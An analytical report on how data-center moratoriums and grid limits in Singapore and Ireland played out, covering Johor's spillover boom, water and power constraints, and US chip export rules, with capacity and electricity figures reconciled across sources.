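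By a rough estimate, new buildings could account for most of the increase to 1,400 MW. CBRE's *Asia Pacific Data Centre Trends H1 2021* (2021) put the colocation pipeline for 2021 to 2024 at 232 MW. Adding Meta's building and Google's third site brings the total to about 407 MW, excluding Google's fourth site and Amazon. Some of the colocation space opened in 2021, so the earlier official figure may already include it. Meta also may not have fitted out all of its halls by May 2024. A change in definition could therefore explain part of the rise, but the figures are also consistent with no change.

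The government and the brokers count different sets of sites. CBRE's 478 MW covers only colocation and leaves out many telecom companies' sites, whereas the government's total also includes cloud and enterprise sites. Cushman & Wakefield counts more than CBRE but evidently less than the government. Rad (2023), in *Singapore's Data Centre Market to Surpass 1GW Milestone by 2024*, gives the firm's count as 917 MW in operation and 209 MW planned or under construction, which together are about 270 MW less than the government reported nine months later.

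Cushman & Wakefield's own figures rise by 517 MW between 2019 and 2023, far more than the 298 MW that Pook listed as under construction. Some of the difference must come from cloud companies' buildings that were not on the list, but the firm may also have widened its coverage. Pook also describes the 400 MW in one place as the power data centers were using, which would be less than their capacity. These problems weaken the claim that capacity more than doubled during the pause, although it clearly grew a lot.

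### Full buildings and rising rents

Customers noticed the pause well before it showed up in the capacity figures. By mid-2021, CBRE put vacancy in Singapore below 1%, compared with 14.6% across Tokyo, Sydney, Singapore and Hong Kong. Operators in the region like to keep about 20% of their space free for expansion, according to CBRE, and existing tenants tend to take the remaining space once less than 10% of a building is unsold. New customers therefore had little chance of finding space in Singapore. Customers had also reserved most of the space due to open by 2023.

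The pandemic also contributed by increasing demand for cloud storage. But it reached Sydney too, where new construction was allowed and a large supply of new space forced several older data centers to lower their rents to keep tenants. In Singapore, by contrast, CBRE expected rents to rise.

The shortage lasted. Cushman & Wakefield (2024) still found a colocation vacancy rate of 1%, the lowest in the region. When Singtel, the national telecom company, opened a 58 MW data center at Tuas around the start of 2026, customers had already committed to more than 90% of its capacity, according to Singtel's *Nxera opens Singapore’s highest power-density, most energy efficient and multi-tenanted data centre*.

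Evidence on prices is thinner. Data Centre Magazine reported rising short-term rents in 2020, and Duncan listed monthly charges as still rising in early 2023. For *Green FinTech and Data Centres in Singapore* (Chow, Lai and Liu, 2023), researchers interviewed 31 people with a stake in the industry. All were frustrated with the moratorium to some degree, and they said it had significantly raised costs for operators and customers. Many had an interest in saying so, but the vacancy figures support them. Customers with sensitive data or a need for very fast responses, such as financial traders, had little choice but to pay, while storage and video streaming could move to cheaper sites across the border.

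Small customers ran out of new space first. Duncan noted that no new retail colocation (space rented in small amounts, often by the rack) had opened since 2021, while Google and other cloud companies were still completing their own buildings in 2022. Growth had largely stopped by then for customers that needed only a few racks, such as banks or software firms. The biggest companies had secured land before the pause and kept expanding for about two more years.

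### Electricity use

Data centers' electricity use rose 24% between 2019 and 2020, at the start of the pause. MCI (2021) put it at 2.75 terawatt-hours in 2019, or 5.3% of national consumption, and at 3.40 terawatt-hours in 2020, or about 7%. Average demand therefore rose from about 314 MW to almost 390 MW.

According to a footnote in the ministry's reply, the 2020 figures cover only January to July. This probably applies to the industry statistics in the same paragraph and not to the 3.40 terawatt-hours. If 3.40 terawatt-hours is 7% of national electricity consumption, the total is about 49 terawatt-hours. That is close to the 52 that the 2019 figures imply for a full year, and much more than the country would have used in seven months.

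Data centers' average electricity demand in 2020, including cooling, was less than 40% of the roughly 1,000 MW of IT capacity that the government reported a year later. Customers had rented almost all the colocation space, but their servers drew far less power than the buildings could supply, so electricity use could have kept rising for years without new buildings.

Whether it did is unclear. The Inquirer article of June 2024 still gives data centers' share as 7%, alongside the 1.4 GW capacity figure. A constant share is unlikely with 40% more capacity, unless the new halls were mostly empty or national consumption rose just as fast. More likely, the article repeats the 2020 estimate. In January 2025, another member of Parliament asked what the share would be once the government's planned expansion was complete. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption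 when data centres' capacities rise* (2025) gave no percentage.

### When growth flattened

The approved projects delayed the pause's effect on capacity by about five years. Official capacity reached 1.4 GW by May 2024 and was still "over" 1.4 GW in February 2026. That figure is rounded and may be out of date, since Singtel's 58 MW at Tuas did not visibly change it. But growth in Cushman & Wakefield's estimate also slowed at about that time. It averaged 117 MW a year between March 2019 and August 2023, then roughly 45 MW a year over the next two years, bringing the estimate to 1 GW (Caillavet, 2025, *APAC Data Centre Pipeline Grew 16% in H1 on AI-Driven Demand*). Wider coverage may have inflated the first rate, but the slowdown is consistent with when the last large projects opened.

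Amsterdam had a weak year about three years after its one-year stop began. Singapore's pause lasted much longer, but its slowdown took two years longer to appear because so much approved capacity was waiting to open.

The slowdown appeared in the pipeline much earlier than in the capacity figures. In mid-2021, CBRE put Singapore's colocation pipeline at about half of its existing capacity, compared with about 80% in Hong Kong, 93% in Sydney and slightly over 100% in Tokyo. Two years later, by Cushman & Wakefield's broader count, the ratio was 23% in Singapore, 141% in Sydney and 160% in Tokyo. Singapore was still the largest data-center city in Asia outside mainland China, but it had little capacity in the pipeline. By mid-2026 Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, had 1,110 MW in operation, according to *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*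 (Foo, 2026).

Before the pause, Singapore's government had been approving about 154 MW a year, or as much as 250 MW a year if most of the 768 MW fell into three years. At the lower rate, four years without approvals would amount to a loss of roughly 600 MW, twice the 300 MW minimum that the government has since promised. This estimate assumes that officials would have kept approving projects at a pace they had already judged too fast. The loss would be smaller if they had slowed approvals without a formal pause, or larger if they had kept up with the demand for AI.

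## Johor builds what Singapore would not, 2020–2026

Johor is the southernmost state of Peninsular Malaysia, and a causeway about a kilometer long connects its capital, Johor Bahru, to Singapore. It has about 26 times as much land as Singapore and much cheaper water and power, according to *The past, present, and future of Johor* (BeBeez, 2025, reprinted from DCD). In 2020 it had almost no data centers. As of mid-2026, Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 MW of operating IT capacity there, with another 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*). That operating capacity is slightly more than the firm had counted in Singapore a year earlier.

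### From almost nothing to 1,110 megawatts

A series for the whole period has to combine counts from several firms. The last column gives the power that data centers across Peninsular Malaysia drew from the grid.

| Date | Operating IT capacity in Johor (MW) | Compiled by | Power drawn, Peninsular Malaysia (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 16, including planned projects | DC Byte | – |
| 2020 | almost zero | AMRO | – |
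| 2023 | 94 | Cushman & Wakefield | 100 (March 2024) |
| End of 2024 | 397 | Knight Frank | 405 |
| Mid-2025 | 487 | DC Byte | 503 |
| End of 2025 | about 900 | Cushman & Wakefield | 850 |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 | Cushman & Wakefield | 1,050 (March) |

The 2019 figure is calculated from DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor*, which reports that total supply grew a hundredfold in five years to nearly 1,600 MW in 2023. The 2020 estimate comes from the *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) by AMRO, a regional body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. The same report contains Knight Frank's figure. The power figures come from Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the peninsula's grid utility, and appear in The Star's *Data centre's robust expansion to drive electricity demand, says Kenanga IB* (2025), Focus Malaysia's *Data centres power up Malaysia’s electricity demand outlook into 2026*, a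 research note by the investment bank Kenanga (2026) and The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026).

The table has no figures for 2021 and 2022, but operating capacity in those years was almost certainly below 94 MW. Johor therefore had very little computing capacity when Singapore's pause ended, though it had many projects planned. Most of the 1,600 MW that DC Byte counted in 2023 was still in the pipeline, and DC Byte (2024) reported that most of the growth had occurred in the previous three years.

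The 2025 counts of Johor's capacity are hard to reconcile. DC Byte counted 487 MW in July and Cushman & Wakefield counted 900 MW in December, which would mean that capacity nearly doubled in half a year. Some of that increase must be real, because the power drawn across the peninsula rose by about 350 MW in the same months. But NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026) reports that JLL counted 1,025 MW in the whole country at the end of 2025. Johor's 900 MW would be almost 90% of that, compared with about 80% a year earlier by Knight Frank's count. Cushman & Wakefield probably includes some halls that the other firms leave out or add later.

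Estimates of unfinished projects differ far more. JLL put capacity under construction in Johor at 1,500 MW in 2026, while Cushman & Wakefield counted 315 MW at the end of 2025 and 602 MW six months later. Cushman & Wakefield counts a project as under construction only if work has started on the site and the operator has announced an opening date. Its total for everything planned or under construction is 3,088 MW, and JLL's is about 7,000 MW. DC Byte's total in July 2025 was just over 5,000 MW, but 3,400 MW of that was at an early stage, meaning developers still lacked some of the land, power or approvals.

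Grid contracts give the largest capacity figures but are the poorest guide to actual computing. By March 2026, TNB had connected 36 data centers with contracts for 4,500 MW, of which they drew 23%. TNB's managers had forecast that data centers would draw 60% to 70% of their connected capacity by the end of 2024, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024), but the actual share was at most 24%. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a government figure of 23,500 MW for the maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centers. That exceeds the record peak demand of all customers on the peninsula, about 21,500 MW, so most of it must be for data halls that are empty or unbuilt.

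Batam, an Indonesian island just south of Singapore, attracted some of the same developers. In 2024, DC Byte named it alongside Johor as a spillover market that had grown exponentially since 2019, but gave no capacity figure for it. Cushman & Wakefield counted 2,382 MW under construction in Southeast Asia in mid-2026, including 1,039 MW in Malaysia and 859 MW in Thailand. The other countries, including Indonesia, had 484 MW combined, so Batam could have had no more than that under construction and must have been building less than Johor.

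### How much did Singapore's pause cause?

*Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the pause and puts the benefit at US$35 billion. That is most of the US$42 billion that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates Johor has attracted in total, as reported in w.media's *Johor DCs could account for 40 percent of state electricity demand* (2026). AMRO is more cautious, listing the pause as one of several causes, along with cheap electricity, tax breaks and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China.

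The size of the boom makes the Reuters version hard to believe. If all of the roughly 600 MW that Singapore may have lost to the pause had moved to Johor, it would account for a little over half of the capacity now operating there, and about a seventh of the 4,198 MW operating, under construction or planned. The DCD feature reports that much of the demand that Singapore turned away went instead to the Klang Valley, the region around Kuala Lumpur.

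Singapore's pause may have contributed to Johor's growth even though more than 90% of Johor's operating capacity opened after 2023. A developer who gave up on Singapore in 2021 still had to buy land, get power and build, and would have opened in 2023 or 2024. Singapore also remained closed to most large projects after the pause formally ended. Its first new awards totaled only about 80 MW, less than a single cloud company seeking 100 MW would have needed. AMRO judges that the new conditions may suit some operators who rent out small amounts of space but are harder for hyperscale companies.

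Several other possible causes appeared at almost the same time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and set off the AI boom. That year Malaysia also introduced a tax scheme that lets new data-center companies choose between a reduced tax rate and an allowance of 60% or 100% of their capital spending. By March 2025 the government had approved 21 projects under the scheme, worth 113.8 billion ringgit. In August 2023 TNB opened a fast track that cut the wait for a grid connection from three or four years to as little as one. Any of these could explain a surge in 2024 and 2025, and capacity data alone cannot separate their effects.

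Johor and the Klang Valley have the same national tax scheme, utility and access to chips, and the Klang Valley had a two-decade head start. Yet Knight Frank counted 397 MW in Johor at the end of 2024 and only 107 MW in the Klang Valley. The most obvious difference is Johor's proximity to Singapore, although Johor also had large industrial plots to offer. According to AMRO, a site in Johor can connect cheaply to Singapore's undersea cables, exchange data with the city quickly and call in its engineers for urgent repairs. Those advantages would have attracted some companies even without Singapore's moratorium.

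Most of the customers were different from the banks and software firms that had first run out of new space in Singapore. DC Byte found that 96% of Johor's live capacity was in buildings made for a particular customer, and that two operators ran 92% of it. They were Bridge Data Centres, part of a Chinese group owned by the American investor Bain Capital, and GDS, a Chinese company whose international arm later became DayOne. This pattern fits cloud companies that wanted to add to their Singapore operations and Chinese companies that wanted AI chips.

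Malaysia also attracted the Chinese companies for a reason unrelated to the pause. The United States has barred them from importing advanced chips since 2022, and according to Mustaffa they have reportedly rented computing in Southeast Asian data centers that could legally install the chips. A company training an AI model this way needs plenty of power but doesn't need to be close to its users. It might have chosen Johor even if Singapore had been open to new data centers, because Singapore lacked the land and cheap electricity.

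The sources don't include a project that Singapore refused and its developer then built in Johor. There may be few such records, because developers had nothing to apply for during the pause. The most likely explanation for Johor's growth is that the pause brought operators there early, before it had a data-center industry, and that AI demand then made the market far larger than anything Singapore had turned away. JLL's Sum Chun Kit similarly says that Johor has "clearly moved beyond being a spillover market".

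### The Nusajaya campus

The largest well-documented site in Johor is DayOne's campus at Nusajaya, west of Johor Bahru. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) reconstructs the campus's history from satellite images, drone images and DayOne's statements. It leaves out three first-phase buildings because the second phase was reportedly the first site in the region able to support large-scale AI computing. Workers began clearing land for the second phase in June 2023.

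| Buildings | Operating by | Total IT capacity (MW) | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | December 2024 | 50 | Archived company web page; the true date may be earlier |
| 3 to 6 | January 2026 | 240 | Buildings looked complete in images |
| 7 to 10 | October 2026 | 473 | Projected from their state in April 2026 |

For the last step, Epoch AI assumed that the four buildings, which looked mostly complete in April, would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity. The earlier total has better support, since DayOne reported 390 MW in service in Johor at the end of January 2026, most of it at Nusajaya. It had reported 120 MW a little over a year before. DayOne alone therefore accounts for a large part of Johor's growth in 2025.

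Epoch AI estimates that the campus holds the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, about three times the average of the 13 American campuses it tracked in late 2025. Epoch assumes the campus has a mix of H100s and Nvidia's newer B300 chips. So a site next to a restricted city can host AI computing at a scale that only the biggest American campuses had reached a year earlier.

It is doubtful that the campus replaced anything in Singapore. At 473 MW, it has more than three times the capacity of Meta's building in Singapore and about a third of Singapore's official total. The government was unlikely to approve a site that large on the island, even without a pause. The campus's users are uncertain, and Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The DCD feature reports that DayOne works with the American cloud company Oracle to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but does not place that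 work at Nusajaya. If ByteDance is the main user, the campus was built more because of American chip policy than because of Singapore's land policy.

### Water, power and the first protests

Johor began vetting projects before most of its capacity opened. In April 2024 the state set up a committee of 20 agencies that reviews each data center's water and electricity needs before the developer can seek planning permission. According to AMRO, the state rejected about 30% of the applications it received between June and October, largely because operators had not shown they would use resources sustainably. EdgeProp reported that officials said in 2025 they would also limit new approvals in Johor Bahru and Iskandar Puteri, the two urban areas nearest Singapore. They had set aside 7,618 acres of industrial land for data centers, including sites farther east and north.

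Johor's strictest-sounding measure came in November 2025. The Star's *Malaysia's data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025) reported that the state would stop approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centers, which a state official said could use up to 50 million liters of water a day. The tiers normally grade how well a site can withstand equipment failures, and big operators rarely build at the two lowest levels, so the ban probably blocked few real projects. The water figure is also implausible for a simple data center. AMRO puts typical use at 4.2 million liters a day per 100 MW, so a site using 50 million would need about 1,200 MW, more than all the data centers now operating in Johor combined.

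In the same month, officials made a less publicized but more substantive request. They asked investors to postpone water-cooled expansions for at least 18 months (Kamil, 2025, *Johor Data Centres Told To Postpone Expansions Until 2027*). The state is building pipelines to bring water south and expects to finish them by mid-2027. Developers could still go ahead with air cooling or other methods (AsiaNews, *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027*). Air cooling generally needs more electricity, so the request shifts part of the burden from the water supply to the grid.

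The state has also approved much less water than operators requested. EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) reports that 19 operating data centers applied for 73 million liters a day and received 21 million. At AMRO's rate, that would cool about 500 MW, less than half of the operating capacity. The rest must use less water than AMRO assumes or get it elsewhere. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that its Johor data center runs entirely on treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed cooling circuit.

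Water became a political issue in late 2026, when a drought lowered six of the state's reservoirs. Officials replied that all 19 sites take their water from the Johor River, not from those reservoirs. *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes the state's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, dismissing claims that data centers would disrupt the supply. But the federal trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained that state governments sometimes get excited about investors and don't calculate how much water they have (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026).

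Malaysia's closest equivalent to a national moratorium exempts AI data centers. In February 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that Malaysia had stopped approving data centers unrelated to AI because of concerns about power and water, according to WaterTechOnline's *Malaysia to restrict data center permits* (2026). He said the limits had begun almost two years earlier and that projects bringing advanced technology and AI were approved easily. In May, the trade ministry was still reviewing 16 new applications for hyperscale sites. Johor's list of projects also seems to have grown, from 42 approvals by mid-2025 to 65 projects in May 2026, although the later figure counts plots of land and may not be comparable.

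Electricity has raised costs more than it has stopped projects. AMRO expected a tariff change in July 2025 to add 10% to 14% to data centers' bills. Johor has since tightened its PUE limits, and operators must use a minimum amount of the power they reserve. But the national Energy Commission sets no fixed cap and approves projects according to the power available (RinggitPlus, *Data Centres Are Already Using Nearly 10% Of Malaysia's Electricity*, 2026). In October 2026 TNB was still promising to connect approved sites within a year (The Star, *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid*, 2026), compared with an average of seven to ten years in the main European hubs. Wood Mackenzie's Alvin Tan, quoted by EdgeProp, sees location as the problem because developers want to build where the local grid is already under the most pressure.

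The DCD feature found no large-scale opposition to data centers in Johor in the fall of 2025. In February 2026, people in the south of the state protested against a data-center complex, the first such protests in Malaysia. By November, a homeowner in Iskandar Puteri was worried about the resale value of a house near new pylons and construction, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Homeowner Raises Resale Concern Over Nearby Data-Center Work* (2026). Protesters have not won a general halt to construction. A Savills analyst told Reuters that tighter scrutiny may send some investment to Thailand, in which case Johor would lose projects to relocation as well as gain them.

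### American chip controls

The most serious threat to Johor's AI capacity was a US export rule. The Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft can keep equipping their sites.

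A second part of the rule requires a license to export chips to any data center, wherever it is, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates at Nusajaya, and practically any AI hall leased to a Chinese company would exceed it.

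The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. A company like ByteDance could therefore keep some of its computing in Johor but would need a license to train large AI models there. The exemption for American companies does not apply here, because it covers only the license for the five countries. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The department will decide case by case.

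Five days after the rule took effect, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities. Malaysia told data-center operators not to host them. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. A former manager of a Malaysian project, who spoke anonymously, said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialize. The former manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese customers, because the expected profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. That would also help explain why Malaysian data centers use so little of their contracted power.

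Projects that lose their chips in Johor cannot avoid the license requirement by moving to Batam, Thailand or back to Singapore, because it applies there too. Other customers may take some of the space. Colocation vacancy in Johor was 0.7% in mid-2026, and the Malaysian company YTL Power had filled its 150 MW and was building another 200 MW for June 2027, according to BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Energy Sector Receive Fresh Boost From DC Growth* (2026). But those figures predate the rule. The first licensing decisions will determine how much of Johor's existing AI capacity Chinese customers can keep using.

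## Ireland restricts grid connections around Dublin, 2021–2025

Ireland restricted data centers by limiting their connections to the power grid. By June 2021, EirGrid had agreed to connect 1,800 MW of data centers and had applications for another 2,000 MW, while Ireland's peak demand was about 5,500 MW. EirGrid's head of regulation gave these figures in a letter warning the energy regulator about the security of the power supply, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. The official also noted that Amsterdam and Singapore had already halted or limited data centers.

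Laws dating back to 1999 obliged EirGrid to connect applicants, so the regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), consulted on three options. It could keep the existing rules, stop new connections for several years, or tell grid operators to favor data centers that put less strain on the system. The CRU chose a version of the last option, according to *The CRU's 3 Criteria for the Connection of Data Centres*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. It issued the new rules on November 23, 2021, as a direction to the grid operators (CRU/21/124).

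### The criteria

The direction required EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the lower-voltage distribution grid, to assess each application on three criteria, set out in a government answer to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament. The first was whether the site was in a constrained area. The second was whether the applicant could install power plants or storage on site that would run on request and at least match the data center's demand. The third was whether the data center could reduce its draw from the grid when the operator asked, with or without its own generators.

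These criteria responded to two separate shortages. Ireland as a whole had too little generating capacity, which a data center with its own power plant would not make worse. The Dublin area also had too little network capacity, and a new power plant there can cause problems. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) explains that generators add to short-circuit current, which in Dublin can already exceed what the circuit breakers can interrupt.

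The CRU did not rank the criteria or set a pass mark. If a grid operator was not satisfied that a connection would suit the needs of the system, it had to stop processing the application. The rules covered the whole country and included applications already under way, but they exempted fully signed agreements. They were much stricter than EirGrid's rules of July 2020, which had let data centers connect in constrained areas if they accepted flexible demand, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

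### EirGrid closes Dublin

Shortly before Christmas 2021, EirGrid began telling operators that new facilities in the Dublin area would not get a grid connection until at least 2028. Business Post's *New Dublin data centres barred from connecting to national grid* first reported this. About 65 of Ireland's 70 data centers were in the Dublin area, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*, so the regional restriction affected nearly the whole industry.

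The news surprised operators, who had read the direction as allowing them to grow in Dublin if they generated their own power. EirGrid's chief executive, Mark Foley, had told an industry event on December 1 that data centers could keep growing if their plans included generation. But EirGrid treated location as the deciding factor. The head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, then phoned Foley and afterward believed that EirGrid would still consider Dublin projects case by case. In January 2022 EirGrid confirmed that it would consider projects case by case only outside Dublin, as RTÉ's *No new data centres for the capital for the foreseeable future* reported.

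EirGrid was considering just under 30 applications when the direction came out. It later said it had closed most of them or was about to, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*. By April 2024, no new data center had won a contract under the direction, according to EirGrid and SONI's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2025–2034*. By June 2025, they counted one. Its capacity may be roughly 100 MVA, because contracts on the transmission grid rose from about 2,000 to 2,100 MVA between the two reports and the number of data-center projects there rose from 16 to 17. Both MVA totals are rounded and include some other technology sites.

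### Was it a moratorium?

The government told parliament that the direction "did not constitute a moratorium" and only introduced new assessment criteria. The CRU had rejected a moratorium as contrary to government policy but reserved the right to impose one later, according to The Journal's *Energy regulator decides against moratorium on new data centres connecting to grid*. Jim Gannon, a CRU commissioner, said the decision "accommodates growth in the sector", quoted in Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications*. The enterprise ministry had told the CRU that a moratorium would be disproportionate, given what data centers contribute to the economy. Friends of the Earth Ireland complained that the CRU had dismissed a moratorium with only a short explanation, and wanted it to take the option more seriously.

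Lawyers and consultants described the outcome as a moratorium. William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* says the criteria were so onerous that they amounted to a de facto moratorium. The law firm Philip Lee uses the same term for greater Dublin and reports "virtually no new connection offers" after November 2021. The consultancy KPMG writes of a "blanket moratorium" in the Dublin region. All three firms advise developers, who had reason to complain about the rules, but EirGrid's own count of new contracts supports their description.

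The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different decisions. The CRU's direction did not rule out connections in any region, but EirGrid's policy ruled them out in Dublin. The CRU came close to conceding this in December 2025, when it announced a replacement for the direction and told grid operators to look at the details of each application "instead of the current broader regional approach". Greater Dublin therefore had a moratorium in practice from about the end of 2021, and the rest of Ireland had conditions that almost nobody met.

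The government would also have made it harder for IDA Ireland to attract investors if it had admitted to a moratorium. The agency had warned that questions about the power supply were "unhelpful" to that work.

### Electricity use nearly doubles

Data centers used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, the year of the direction. The table converts the CSO's metered figures into average megawatts. The last two columns use only the fourth quarter, which shows changes during the year sooner than the annual average does.

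| Year | Consumption (GWh) | Annual growth | Average demand (MW) | Average demand, October–December (MW) | Rise from a year earlier (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 | 14% | 284 | 304 | 37 |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 346 | 386 | 82 |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 458 | 484 | 98 |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 602 | 660 | 176 |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 724 | 753 | 93 |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 796 | 829 | 76 |
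| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 875 | 902 | 73 |

Data centers' average electricity demand rose by 417 MW in four years. All other customers combined increased their use by only 3%, so data centers accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in Ireland's metered consumption. Their share of the total rose from 14% to 23%.

Growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025, but the percentages exaggerate the slowdown because each year started from a higher base. In megawatts, data centers added about as much demand in 2024 and 2025 as in 2020, before the direction, and twice as much as in 2019. 2022 was the exceptional year, with fourth-quarter demand rising by 176 MW. The CSO may also revise the 2025 figures up slightly as it identifies more new sites.

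### The contracts behind the growth

EirGrid was able to contract over 2 GW of data centers without major grid reinforcements because Dublin already had spare capacity. In the 1980s Ireland built two 400-kilovolt lines to the city from Moneypoint, a power station on the west coast. Together with other lines from the 1970s and 1980s, they gave Dublin far more grid capacity than it needed at the time. By 2026 EirGrid judged that this spare capacity was largely gone.

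Most of the contracted power was still unused. The earlier of the two EirGrid and SONI assessments put contracts at about 2,300 MVA and 2023 demand at 867 MVA, or 38% of the contracted amount. A year later, contracts were at about 2,400 MVA and demand was 40% of that. Companies could still increase their demand by more than 1,400 MVA. Nearly all of this unused capacity was in greater Dublin, under contracts that predate the direction.

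These totals are hard to reconcile with the 1,800 MW figure from June 2021. That figure probably includes sites already in operation, although The Irish Times took it to mean sites that had yet to connect. If it covered only unconnected sites, the later totals would be much higher. The total could have risen to 2,300 MVA without EirGrid signing contracts during the moratorium. The later figure includes about 300 MVA on the distribution grid, which the 1,800 MW may have left out, and EirGrid could also have signed agreements between June and November 2021.

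Companies contract for much more power than they use because they reserve enough for a whole campus long before they finish and fill it. EirGrid's forecast covers 22 data-center projects with an average contract of around 100 MVA, enough for several large buildings. EirGrid has observed in its real-time data that demand from these sites rises gradually over the year, and it assumes the same gradual rise in its forecasts.

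Figures for building capacity suggest that much of the growth came from filling halls that already existed or were nearly ready. In November 2021, Ireland had about 900 MW of data-center capacity and eight projects under construction that would add 255 MW, according to Capacity's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland's 23bn data centre market*. KPMG reports 1,150 MW in operation in Dublin in the first half of 2025, close to the combined total of 1,155 MW. The match is partly luck, because the first source covers all of Ireland and the two may count capacity differently. The difference in area is small, however, since greater Dublin has about 97% of the country's capacity.

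By these counts, capacity grew by about 28% while consumption nearly doubled. Average demand rose from about half of capacity in 2021 to about three-quarters in early 2025. Even at full power, and with 20% more for cooling, an extra 250 MW of computing equipment would have drawn only about 300 MW, so the rest of the 417 MW increase must have come from older data centers. With Knight Frank's higher count for Dublin, 1,266 MW in 2025, new buildings could have accounted for more of the increase, but they would not have filled immediately.

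### Growth forecast to 2034 without new contracts

EirGrid expects existing data-center contracts to support growth for another decade. In its December 2025 announcement, the CRU cites a forecast that data centers will use 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 14.6 in 2034, when they would account for 31% of national demand. The 2034 figure, an average of about 1,670 MW, matches the middle scenario of the earlier EirGrid and SONI assessment, which assumes no data centers beyond those with contracts.

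| Data from | Demand at the start (MVA) | Final year | Low (MVA) | Median (MVA) | High (MVA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 867 in 2023 | 2034 | 1,289 | 1,680 | 2,067 |
| June 2025 | 959 in 2024 | 2035 | 1,402 | 1,870 | 2,183 |

Even the high scenarios stay below the contracted total, because EirGrid assumes from experience that companies will never use some of the power they have reserved. In the newer median scenario, demand rises by an average of 83 MVA a year, slightly less than the 92 MVA these sites added in 2024. Ireland's data centers could therefore keep growing at about their recent pace until 2035 without new contracts.

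EirGrid expected data centres to use 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025, but the CSO metered 7.66. Perhaps two-thirds of the difference comes from technology sites that EirGrid includes and the CSO leaves out. This estimate is based on EirGrid's figures for 2023 and 2024, which were about 15% above the CSO's for the fourth quarter. The rest is an overestimate of how fast the sites would fill. EirGrid now expects very strong growth to last until 2031, whereas its earlier assessment had growth easing after 2026.

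### What the limit blocked

EirGrid held applications for 2,000 MW in June 2021, which is a rough upper limit on what the direction initially blocked. If mostly the same applications were still open in November, they averaged nearly 70 MW each. Some would have failed anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft and Amazon have had to cancel several new data centers* reports that an EirGrid spokesperson said in 2022 that many applicants had decided not to go ahead. However, the criteria may have driven those decisions.

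The clearest individual case is Dataplex, a developer that went into voluntary liquidation in August 2022. Its co-founder, Eddie Kilbane, said EirGrid had refused power contracts for two Dublin projects after a 12-month wait, even though both had full technical approval (Data Center Frontier, *Data Center Firms Feel the Business Impact of Dublin Power Constraints*). Dataplex had earlier turned a Dublin office development into a 10 MW data center, so it was an experienced builder and had already committed money.

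Microsoft and Amazon also put a €2 billion expansion in Ireland on hold, according to Engadget's *Microsoft and Amazon reportedly halt plans to build data centers in Ireland*, which cites The Times. The expansion included one planned Amazon site and two planned Microsoft sites. TechRadar added that Microsoft was looking at the UK, Spain and Germany instead. These reports are more specific than anything on record for Amsterdam's 2019 moratorium, but neither company had commented, and the reports do not identify sites abroad that replaced the Irish ones.

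Planning permission was a smaller obstacle. In early 2022, developers in the Dublin area had permission for 30 data centers they had not started building, and had applied for seven more. Each project also needed a separate grid contract, as the government later reminded parliament (Oireachtas, 2024), so RTÉ was too optimistic when it concluded in 2022 that there might be "little or no lull" in building before connections resumed in 2028. From July 2022, burning gas on site to avoid relying on the grid went against government policy.

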